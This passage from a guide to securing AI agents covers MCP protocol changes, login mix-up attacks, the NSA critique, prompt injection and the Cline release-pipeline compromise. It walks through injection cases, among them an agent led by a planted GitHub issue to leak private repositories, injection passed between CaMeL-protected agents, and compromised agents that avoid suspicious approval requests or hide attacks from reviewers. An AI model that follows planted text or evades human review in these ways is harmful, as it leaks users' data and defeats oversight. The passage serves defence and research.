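   "arguments":{"day":"2026-12-04"},
   "_meta":{
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

The lines at the top are headers, which network equipment can read without opening the message. The part in braces is the body, which names the tool and its input. The server replies with the same `id` and, in this case, a list of issue titles, which the host adds to the context.

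Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check every input, control access and limit how often clients can call them. Most of the safety rules for clients are only recommendations. Clients should let a person refuse any call and should show the inputs before sending them, but a client that never asks for approval still conforms to the specification.

Clients also have to distinguish between tools with the same name. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the specification advises clients to add a prefix for each server. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as the prefix, since another server can choose the same one.

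### What changed in July 2026

Until July, a client opened each connection with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session ID for the client to send with later requests. The NSA had warned that someone who hijacked a session could pose as the legitimate client. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the protocol's session IDs. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, along with an access token if the server requires a login. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, and Model Context Protocol (2026) presented the change mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to scale, rather than more secure.

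A server that has to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished report, now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back with the next call. The handle therefore enters the context and probably the transcript, where more people may see it than would have seen a session ID. The server has to check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller.

Servers are also not allowed to show different tools on different connections, or to change the list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. If Ruth and the nightly job have the same permissions, a compliant server will therefore show her the same tools during her review as it shows the job. A malicious server can ignore the rule, and even a compliant one may change its list over time.

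The protocol also changed how servers ask the user for something. Servers could previously send such requests to the client themselves, and an earlier version recommended, but didn't require, that they do so only while handling a call. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) made that a requirement, so that users see a prompt only when a call is under way. In the final version, the server responds to a call by specifying what it still needs, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. The server may include a record of its progress for the client to send back. Because that record leaves the server's control, a server that relies on it has to check that nobody has altered it.

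#### Headers, cached lists and traces

Requests like the one above must now include the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. A company can therefore put a gateway in front of its servers that allows `closed_issues` and blocks `delete_project` without reading the body. But a request could have the permitted name in its header and the forbidden one in its body. TrueFoundry's *MCP Streamable HTTP wire protocol* describes a rule that makes such a mismatch an error. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server behind it to compare the two.

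Servers can also request that clients copy certain inputs into headers, such as the region where a database query should run. Server developers shouldn't mark passwords or personal data for copying, because every gateway along the route can read the headers.

Tool lists now come with caching rules, mostly to save time. The server must state how many milliseconds a client may treat the list as fresh, and whether the list is public or private. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the time limit a hint, since the server may change its tools sooner. If the tracker company sets a limit of five minutes and then withdraws a bad tool description, some agents may keep using the old text for up to five minutes. They may keep it longer if the server is down, because clients are allowed to use an expired copy when they can't fetch a new one.

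Labeling a tool list public can leak information, because a shared gateway may hand a public list to anyone, even if the original request needed a login. Suppose the tracker shows an administrator's tool only to Ruth but labels her list public. Jonas's agent might then receive the tool's description from the gateway. The server must still refuse his call, because the label doesn't replace access control. The team should also run its hash check on copies from a gateway, since somebody could change the text there too.

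The July version also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that an operator can use these identifiers to follow one tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. This helps with investigations that cross several companies' systems, provided each company records the identifiers. But the identifiers aren't evidence of who made a call, because the naming convention doesn't stop a client from writing a false one.

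Körbächer (2026) points out in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that headers, cache hints and traces move work from application developers to infrastructure teams. Those teams may never have read a tool description, so a company has to decide who reviews a gateway's cache settings.

#### Checking who answered a login

When a user connects an agent to a protected server, the client opens a login page in the browser. The page comes from an authorization server, which may belong to a different company. After the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.

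A client with many MCP servers deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker gets the client to send them a code that an honest authorization server issued. Lauber (2026) proposed a check against this in March, and the final specification includes it. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client records its chosen authorization server before opening the login page, then compares that record with the issuer named in the response's `iss` field.

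| Has the authorization server announced that it sends `iss`? | Is `iss` in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the record and reject any difference |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the record and reject any difference |
| No | No | Proceed |

The gap in the last row exists because authorization servers are only advised to send the field. A user of an honest server that doesn't send it gets no protection. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version. The comparison is also strict, so an operator who writes the address with a final slash in one place and without it in another will lock users out.

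Clients must now keep separate credentials for each authorization server and register again if a service moves to a new one. In the newly preferred way to register, a client gives the address of a web page that describes it, and the authorization server fetches that page. This ties the client to a domain, but the authorization server must fetch an address supplied by an unknown client, so its operator has to block requests to internal systems.

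A team can't assume that its connections follow any of these rules yet. On the day of the release, Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was still rolling out support across its products. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes how the official TypeScript library falls back to the old handshake for older servers. Gustavo (2026) notes in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec* that a server that correctly follows the previous version isn't vulnerable just because the version is old. But the team should record which version each connection uses, because a connection on the old version still has sessions to protect.

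### The official list of risks

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists attacks on MCP software and the defences that developers must or should build against them. Several of the strongest defences are recommended rather than required.

The first risk is a confused deputy, in this case an MCP server that passes requests to another company's service. David C used the phrase for a model that outsiders mislead. The server uses one fixed identity with the service for all its clients. Once a user approves that identity, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives the code that gives access to the user's account.

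To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's consent separately for each client before sending the user to the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The server must also reject a return address that differs in any way from the registered one.

Token passthrough happens when a server accepts an access token meant for a different service and forwards it. The other service's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party, and a thief can use one stolen token in several places. Servers must refuse any token not issued for them, and clients must name the intended server when they request a token. If the tracker's MCP server needs data from a billing service, it therefore needs a separate token for that service.

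A malicious server can also direct a client's requests into the company's network, because during login the client fetches several addresses that the server supplies. One of these could point to the cloud provider's internal service that gives credentials to programs on the same machine. Clients that run on company servers must consider this risk and take suitable measures. Recommended measures include requiring encrypted connections, blocking private addresses and checking every redirect. Checking only the domain name isn't enough, because a domain can point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. An outgoing proxy that refuses internal destinations is more dependable.

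Stolen state handles are dangerous if the server treats anyone who has a handle as its owner. Servers with logins must verify every request and not accept a handle as proof of identity. They should also make handles random, let them expire and store each one under the user's verified identity. Someone who finds another user's handle in a transcript could then not use it from their own account.

An attacker can compromise a local server through the program itself or through the command that starts it. A website may also reach a local server that accepts web requests. A client that offers one-click installation must show the whole command, warn that it will run code, and wait for approval. The client should also run the server in a sandbox, but this is not required. Showing the command helps only users who understand it, so a sandbox would protect most people better than the dialog.

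The last of these six risks is an unsafe login link. The server chooses the address of the login page, and a poorly written client may open it in a way that lets part of the address run as code. Clients must accept only ordinary web addresses, with unencrypted ones allowed only on the user's own machine during development. Clients must not open these addresses through a command shell.

The maintainers also warn against broad permissions. A server can begin with a token that allows only reading, and ask for more permissions when a call needs them. But if the server's first reply doesn't specify which permissions it needs, the client requests every permission the server advertises. The maintainers argue that this is acceptable because a general-purpose client can't judge which permissions matter and the user can still decline. But users will probably grant them all, since most want to finish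 the login.

These entries are mostly about logins and running programs. Harmful tool descriptions and text planted in tool results need other defences. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, lists a wider range of threats, including failure to separate input from instructions and missing integrity checks.

### The NSA's criticisms and the July version

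The NSA published its critique on 20 May 2026, when the November 2025 version was current, so some of its complaints are out of date.

| What the NSA criticised | What the July version does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Tightens the rules for those who use it | It remains optional |
| No exchange of role permissions | Lets a server list only the tools that a caller's permissions cover | Each server still defines its own permissions, and may define none |
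| No check of message integrity | Nothing; the issuer check covers only logins | A signature on tool lists, calls or results |
| A trusted server can gain capabilities without new consent | Provides a new channel for notices that the tool list has changed | Any duty to ask the user again |
| Weak handling of sessions and tokens | Removes protocol sessions | A required lifetime or revocation procedure for tokens |
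| Servers can make requests of clients | Replaces these with replies to a client's own call | Protection against a misleading question during a call |
| Poor audit logs | Standardises trace identifiers | Any duty to keep a log |

The fourth row matters most for the supply chain. A server that offers change notices should send one when its tools change, but only to clients that have requested them. The notice only prompts the client to fetch the new list, which the client may show to the model immediately, without involving the user. The team therefore still has to add Ruth's hash check.

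The maintainers know about this gap. The charter of their Security Interest Group, on the Model Context Protocol website, includes the question of whether a change after approval should count as a new version, require new approval or be treated as a security event. The group is also working on how a server can prove its identity and how a client can verify a local program before starting it.

Some of the NSA's criticisms concern problems that no protocol could fully solve. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that the specification itself says the protocol can't enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. A message format can't force a host to show an accurate dialog. But the protocol could require signatures and define what a client must do when a tool's description changes, and the July version does neither.

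### The dispute over local commands

The host starts a local server by running a command, which it usually reads from a settings file. The official MCP libraries pass that command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the connection fails with an error, but the command has already run.

In 2026 researchers at OX Security, a company that sells code-security tools, argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that this is a flaw in the protocol's design. They reported running commands on six live platforms and finding serious vulnerabilities in products by different makers. In some, a stranger could enter a command through a web form. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text could change the settings without any action by the user. The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 MCP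 registries, and nine accepted it.

OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries so that they would start only servers described in an approved manifest, or run only commands on a list. Either change would reach every product built on the libraries. Without one, OX has to persuade each maker separately, which is slow. Of the ten affected products in its table, three had a fix, one had a warning, and six had only been reported.

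According to OX, Anthropic declined because the behaviour was expected and developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the library. In Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers reason that the client starts a local server, often with the client's own privileges, so a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They add that the local transport is not a sandbox, and that whoever runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits.

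That reasoning is sound for a user who installs a malicious server, because a library can't make a malicious program safe by checking the command that starts it. But the reasoning doesn't fully answer OX, whose main examples involve an outsider who chooses the command on someone else's machine. In those examples, the host isn't malicious and the user never decided to run anything.

The security vendor ARMO accepts the findings but blames how products handle their settings. This seems right about each vulnerability individually, because a product that lets strangers edit a start command would be unsafe with any library that runs programs. But when ten products have the same flaw, it is reasonable to ask whether the library could make that flaw harder to introduce.

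OX's proposed fixes have limits too. Upsonic, one of its ten cases, already had a list of permitted commands, but an attacker could get around it because the list included package runners, which can download and run almost anything given the right arguments. Manifests would be stricter, but somebody would have to approve them, and the registry test suggests that many registries would approve nearly anything. A useful compromise would be for the libraries to refuse unlisted commands unless the developer switches the check off. Developers would spend a little time on this with each new server, but it would prevent the most careless uses.

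The 150 million figure counts downloads of the libraries, including repeat downloads, and a copy is dangerous only where an outsider can influence the command. OX also counted more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and gave 200,000 as the upper limit for vulnerable instances. The vulnerabilities in named products and the commands run on six platforms are much stronger evidence than these totals.

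The hypothetical team can act before the dispute ends. Karim puts the database server's start command in the signed release, where neither the agent nor a stranger's repository can change it. He runs the server in a container that can reach only the test database.

Ruth creates a separate read-only tracker login for the nightly job. If the tracker company doesn't offer read-only logins, she can put a gateway in front of the connection that permits only `closed_issues` for that job. The gateway should check the body of each request as well as the headers. Otherwise, a program that obtained the job's token could name the permitted tool in the header and a different one in the body, and Ruth would have to trust the tracker company to notice. The full-access token must also stay in the gateway, or the program could use it to contact the tracker directly.

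### Agents that call other agents

MCP was designed for agents that use tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) is for agents that hand work to other agents. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. The calling agent reads the other agent's "agent card", a file that gives its address, skills and login methods, and then sends it a task in ordinary language or structured data. The task may take hours, and the second agent can ask questions along the way.

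The main security difference between an MCP tool and an A2A agent is how much the caller can inspect. An MCP tool has a defined input format. A remote server's code is hidden, but a reviewer can at least compare each call with the tool's stated purpose. An A2A agent decides how to do the task, using its own model, prompts, tools and suppliers, and the protocol by design lets it keep all of these private. The boundary isn't sharp, since an MCP tool may also have an agent behind it.

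A2A lets publishers sign their agent cards, which helps a caller confirm who wrote the card. The signature doesn't cover the agent's prompt or model. If the tracker company replaced `closed_issues` with an agent that answers questions about issues, Ruth could pin the agent's card but wouldn't know when the company changed the agent's instructions. She could limit which data the team's agent sends and what it may do with the answer, but she couldn't list what the company's agent had read before it replied.

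## Treating tool outputs as untrusted input

The nightly job receives issue titles that customers wrote, and any of them could contain an instruction. This is true even if the tracker company is honest, nobody has tampered with its `closed_issues` tool, the tool's description matches the hash Ruth stored, and encryption protects the connection. A signature on the company's replies would prove only that the company had sent them.

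Yang and colleagues use the term "man in the environment" for an attacker who writes something where an agent will read it, such as on a wiki or a forum. Encryption prevents a man in the middle from altering messages between two computers, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because an uncompromised tool delivers the attacker's text unaltered.

Once this text is in the context, the model may mistake a customer's sentence for an instruction. If it does, its next tool call carries the agent's credentials and looks like an ordinary authorised request to the service that receives it. Chu traced every tool-layer attack in a survey of 116 papers to this misplaced trust in who is giving the instructions.

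Text planted in a tool output can also reach other agents. The NSA warns that a second agent may treat the first agent's output as a prompt, even if the first was only reporting what it had read. The planted text may also end up in the agent's memory.

### The GitHub MCP server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which an agent published private data even though none of its tools were malicious. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public repository, where anyone could open an issue. They planted text in an issue in the public repository, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

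The agent fetched the issues through GitHub's official MCP server and followed the planted text. It read the private repositories and put some of their contents into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server had worked as designed, so Invariant concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking would prevent the leak. But the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". They gave no success rate, so the test shows that such a leak is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen.

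Invariant, which develops security tools for agents, proposed a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. A program outside the model enforces the rule, so it would have stopped this leak whatever the model did. The rule would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix from one repository to another.

GitHub has since added two protections. One, introduced in August 2025, makes the server scan tool calls on public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials, and block any it finds (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's documentation lists this as on by default. The scan probably wouldn't have helped in Invariant's test, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

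The other protection is lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) announced that December. Users have to switch it on. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any issues and comments written by people who aren't allowed to change the code. That would have kept the agent from seeing the planted issue, but many open-source maintainers want an agent to read outsiders' bug reports.

Lockdown mode also had a flaw. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that a server with several users could check an author against the first user's view of a repository, and so let an outsider's text through. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* recommends updating to version 1.1.2, which fixes the flaw.

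### Limits on what an agent can do

The most dependable protections still work when the model follows planted instructions. If the agent in Invariant's test had held a token for the public repository only, GitHub would have refused its requests for the private ones. This is a simple application of least privilege, but it requires somebody to work out what access each task needs.

A sandbox can protect the keys and documents on a developer's machine but, like the one in Codex, may not cover calls to remote tools. An outbound network filter like the team's proxy would have missed the leak in Invariant's test, because the data left through GitHub, which a developer's filter must allow. So the team also has to consider who can read what the agent writes to each allowed address.

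In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination that made the leak possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents a leak. A token limited to public repositories removes access to private data, and lockdown mode removes most text from strangers. Removing the way to send data out is harder, because an agent can send data just by opening a web page, as part of the address it requests. An agent that cannot send data can still delete files or write faulty code, so separating these three things protects secrets but little else.

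The hypothetical team's developer sessions have all three, since they combine private code, customers' issues and a tracker where customers can read the replies. The team could have one agent read the issues and another edit the code, but the first agent still has to pass the bug report to the second. If it passes the report on as free text, the second agent can still receive any instruction planted in it.

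### Separating planning from reading

Some designs try to let an agent use untrusted text without following instructions in it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to apply the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
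|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
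| Dual model | A planning model handles untrusted text only as named variables, which a model without tools fills in | Change the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database search |

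The last pattern is mainly for chatbots whose users may be hostile. All six patterns make the agent less flexible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

Their safest design for a coding agent shows how much flexibility an agent can lose this way. A model without tools reads outside documentation and converts it into a strict list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent sees only that list. The conversion would probably remove a planted instruction, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

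#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known design of the "code, then execute" kind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John:

1. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no tool outputs. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries formatted and e-mails the result to John.
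2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps the calendar entries in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks them against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

A planted calendar entry can't add another e-mail, because the program sends only one. It could still change what John reads. If the program has branches, the entry could influence which branch runs, but it couldn't create a new one.

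The guarantee depends on CaMeL's interpreter tracking every value correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that the interpreter can miss some indirect influences, so a value may keep its trusted label even though it depends on untrusted data.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Combining these tasks with planted instructions produces 949 attacked tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) used AgentDojo to compare their own defence, also called CapLite, with four existing ones on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run locally.

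| Defence | What the agent's model writes for it | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
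| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules then check | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

A small model's mistakes let attacks through when it writes its own permissions, whereas its mistakes in writing a CaMeL program mostly make the task fail because the program doesn't run. Programs failed to execute in more than 15% of runs on eight of the models and in 68% on one.

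CapLite avoids both problems by taking the security decisions away from the model. Before the model reads any tool output, it lists every action that changes something. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount, object and address it affects. The zero attack success rate in the table follows almost directly from this rule, since the benchmark counts only attacks that need a tool call. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message or stop planted text from changing the agent's final answer.

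Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five commercial models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures they examined happened because the agent discovered that it needed another step but could no longer change the program.

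The older tests may no longer show how much a defence helps such models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives some support for this. In that study, a recent model with no defence resisted all the selected cases from existing tests, but 17.5% of attacks in newly generated cases succeeded against it.

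CaMeL cut that to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of the tasks. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 new cases, so CaMeL's figure may reflect a single successful attack. The new cases show that a perfect score on an old test doesn't prove safety, but they are too few to rank similar defences.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to message a colleague called Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and they planted an instruction in the database.

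The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the planted text in it, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an e-mail that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which the model can use but not read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool output. Across the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two-part requests. The extra protection lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

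The remedy requires every agent to run the same kind of interpreter. The invented team could arrange this for its own agents, but not for an agent run by the tracker company.

### A worked example

The team currently requires a person to approve every write to the tracker, and Lena would like to stop approving the harmless ones. Fides, another data-flow defence, gives data two labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes. The team does much the same:

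| Data in a developer's session | May it choose what the agent acts on? | Private? |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's request | Yes, trusted | Yes |
| Instruction file and the team's code | No, though reviewed | Yes |
| A customer's issue | No, untrusted | No |
| Test database | No, untrusted | Yes |
| Anything the model writes | No, untrusted if it has read untrusted text | Yes, if it has read private data |

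A program outside the model lets the agent write only to targets that Lena's request names, and open only web addresses that she names or that are on the team's list. A person must approve the text before anything private goes where customers can read it.

Lena asks the agent to fix the bug in issue 412 on a branch called fix-412, post a summary on the issue, and close it along with any duplicates. A customer wrote issue 412, and customers can read the replies. These are some of the calls the agent might try to make:

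| Tool call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files on branch fix-412 | Allowed | Lena named the branch |
| Close issue 412 | Allowed | Lena named the issue, and the call carries no text |
| Open an unlisted web address from the issue | Blocked | The address came from a customer |
| Copy database rows into a comment on issue 398 | Blocked | Lena didn't name issue 398, and the rows are private |
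| Copy database rows into a comment on issue 412 | Blocked | The rows are private |
| Post the summary of the fix on issue 412 | Waits for Lena | The model read private code before writing it |
| Close issue 377, which the customer calls a duplicate | Blocked | Lena didn't name issue 377 |

The rule about targets would not be enough on its own. If the customer who wrote issue 412 were an attacker, they could have the database rows sent back to that issue, and the rule would allow it because Lena named the issue herself. CapLite has the same gap because it doesn't restrict the text of messages.

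The rules also block helpful references, because the program can't distinguish them from planted ones. Even if issue 377 really is a duplicate, Lena has to look at it and name it in a second request. In Xu and colleagues' test, 8 to 12% of CapLite's failures were cases where the user had described a target without naming it.

The summary still needs her approval, so the rules save her less work than she hoped. The team could exempt short standard replies from approval, such as "fixed in the next release", because they reveal no code. The rules also don't check the code on the branch. Planted text could have influenced that code, so somebody has to review it before merging.

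### Filters and model training

A filter, often using another model, checks tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. A filter is easier to add than CaMeL because the agent can keep working as before, but the filter can miss an attack.

*The Devil is in the Context* tested two filters, PromptArmor and one based on a small language model called DeBERTa. Each let 7.5% of the new attacks through, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. A team therefore has to test how much ordinary work a filter disrupts as well as how many attacks it stops.

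A filter may also need retesting when the model changes. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that a defence that halves successful attacks on Claude Haiku may not reduce them at all on Llama 3.1 8B. Filters that did well on fixed tests have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

Model developers also train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the results have improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. All 13 were vulnerable, and the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several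 times, most recently in August.

Figures for later Claude models come from Anthropic's own reports, as covered by VentureBeat in early 2026 and The Decoder in the summer.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
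| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts, so a single rate for a model means little without them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly in the chat. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

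These improvements may be enough protection for an agent with little access. But an attacker can plant the same text where many agents will read it. If the 2.0% rate held outside the test, an attacker with 15 attempts at each of 1,000 agents would succeed against about 20 of them. Some agents start automatically whenever someone opens a public issue, so an attacker can easily make repeated attempts.

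### Human approval

A person can stop an attack that has got past every other defence, but only if they notice it, which is unlikely if they get too many approval requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out in the design patterns paper that a compromised coding agent can also avoid asking for anything suspicious. For example, instead of downloading a malicious package, it could add the package's name to the code and leave the developer to install it later.

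Reading the agent's final answer isn't an adequate check either. In Gray Swan's competition, a successful attack had to leave no sign in that answer, and participants managed this 8,648 times. Anyone checking the agent's work therefore has to see an action before it happens. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that defence systems often ask a person only when an action breaks a rule, which keeps the number of questions down.

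#### The joint government guidance

On 30 April 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It illustrates the danger with an imaginary purchasing agent that can use a company's finance systems, e-mail and contracts. In this example, an attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all the agent's access and can then change contracts and approve payments.

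The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions its task needs. Credentials should expire when the task is done. The system should check permissions at every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

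This advice is sound, but some of it is hard to apply as written. A coding agent contacts outside addresses constantly, so requiring approval only for addresses not already on a permitted list would be more practical than requiring it for every connection. The guidance also suggests having several agents jointly approve actions of moderate risk. That may catch ordinary mistakes, but the same planted text could mislead all the agents that read it.

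The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what coding agents already do, and the same document also explains how to approve high-stakes actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) more flexibly advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's permissions and autonomy.

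For the invented team, posting a comment that customers can read is one of the few actions worth interrupting someone for. The approval window should show Lena the comment's full text, who will be able to read it and which private sources the agent has read. The question "Allow the agent to use the issue tracker?" would omit all of this information.

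## Letting agents install packages and work in release pipelines

If planted text affects a release through the invented team's agent, every customer installs the result, whereas only the people who read an issue would see a bad comment the agent posted there.

A release pipeline is the series of automated jobs that test, build and publish a program. Many projects run theirs on GitHub Actions, which starts workflows in response to events in the repository, such as a code change or a new issue. Some of these workflows hold the credentials for publishing releases. Maintainers now also use workflows to start agents that sort issues, review changes and write release notes. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public repositories, so an agent may read a stranger's text in the same pipeline that holds the publishing credentials. An attacker who uses that text to obtain the credentials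 can publish releases under the project's name, and the compromise then spreads to the project's users as it would from any other software library.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for such paths in 13,392 workflows that use AI. Their tool reported 519 possible vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, so at most 3.7% of the workflows had an exploitable vulnerability. They told maintainers about 187 of the 343 new vulnerabilities. Only 26 maintainers had replied when the paper appeared, and 24 of the cases had been accepted or fixed.

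The harm that an "exploitable" design allows varies widely. In an example adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository, an agent reads each new issue and chooses labels, which a script then applies. A stranger might get an issue mislabelled, which does little harm. The same design is dangerous if the agent can run commands, or if the script uses the agent's answer for something more important than a label.

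Wang and colleagues also found that only 21 of 1,033 ready-made "AI-assisted" actions let a project control who may start them. That figure makes the situation look slightly worse than it is, because 301 of the actions didn't use a language model and the researchers judged them all mainly by their published settings.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is a coding agent available as a code editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, describe how an outsider published a release in the company's name.

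On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new issue. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, whose title went straight into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow couldn't change Cline's code and held no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache of downloaded libraries with the nightly release job. Someone who took over the issue workflow could replace the cached files, and the nightly job would then run the replacements with access to its publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because Cline used the same publisher accounts and npm package for nightly and ordinary releases.

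Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach the company again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens.

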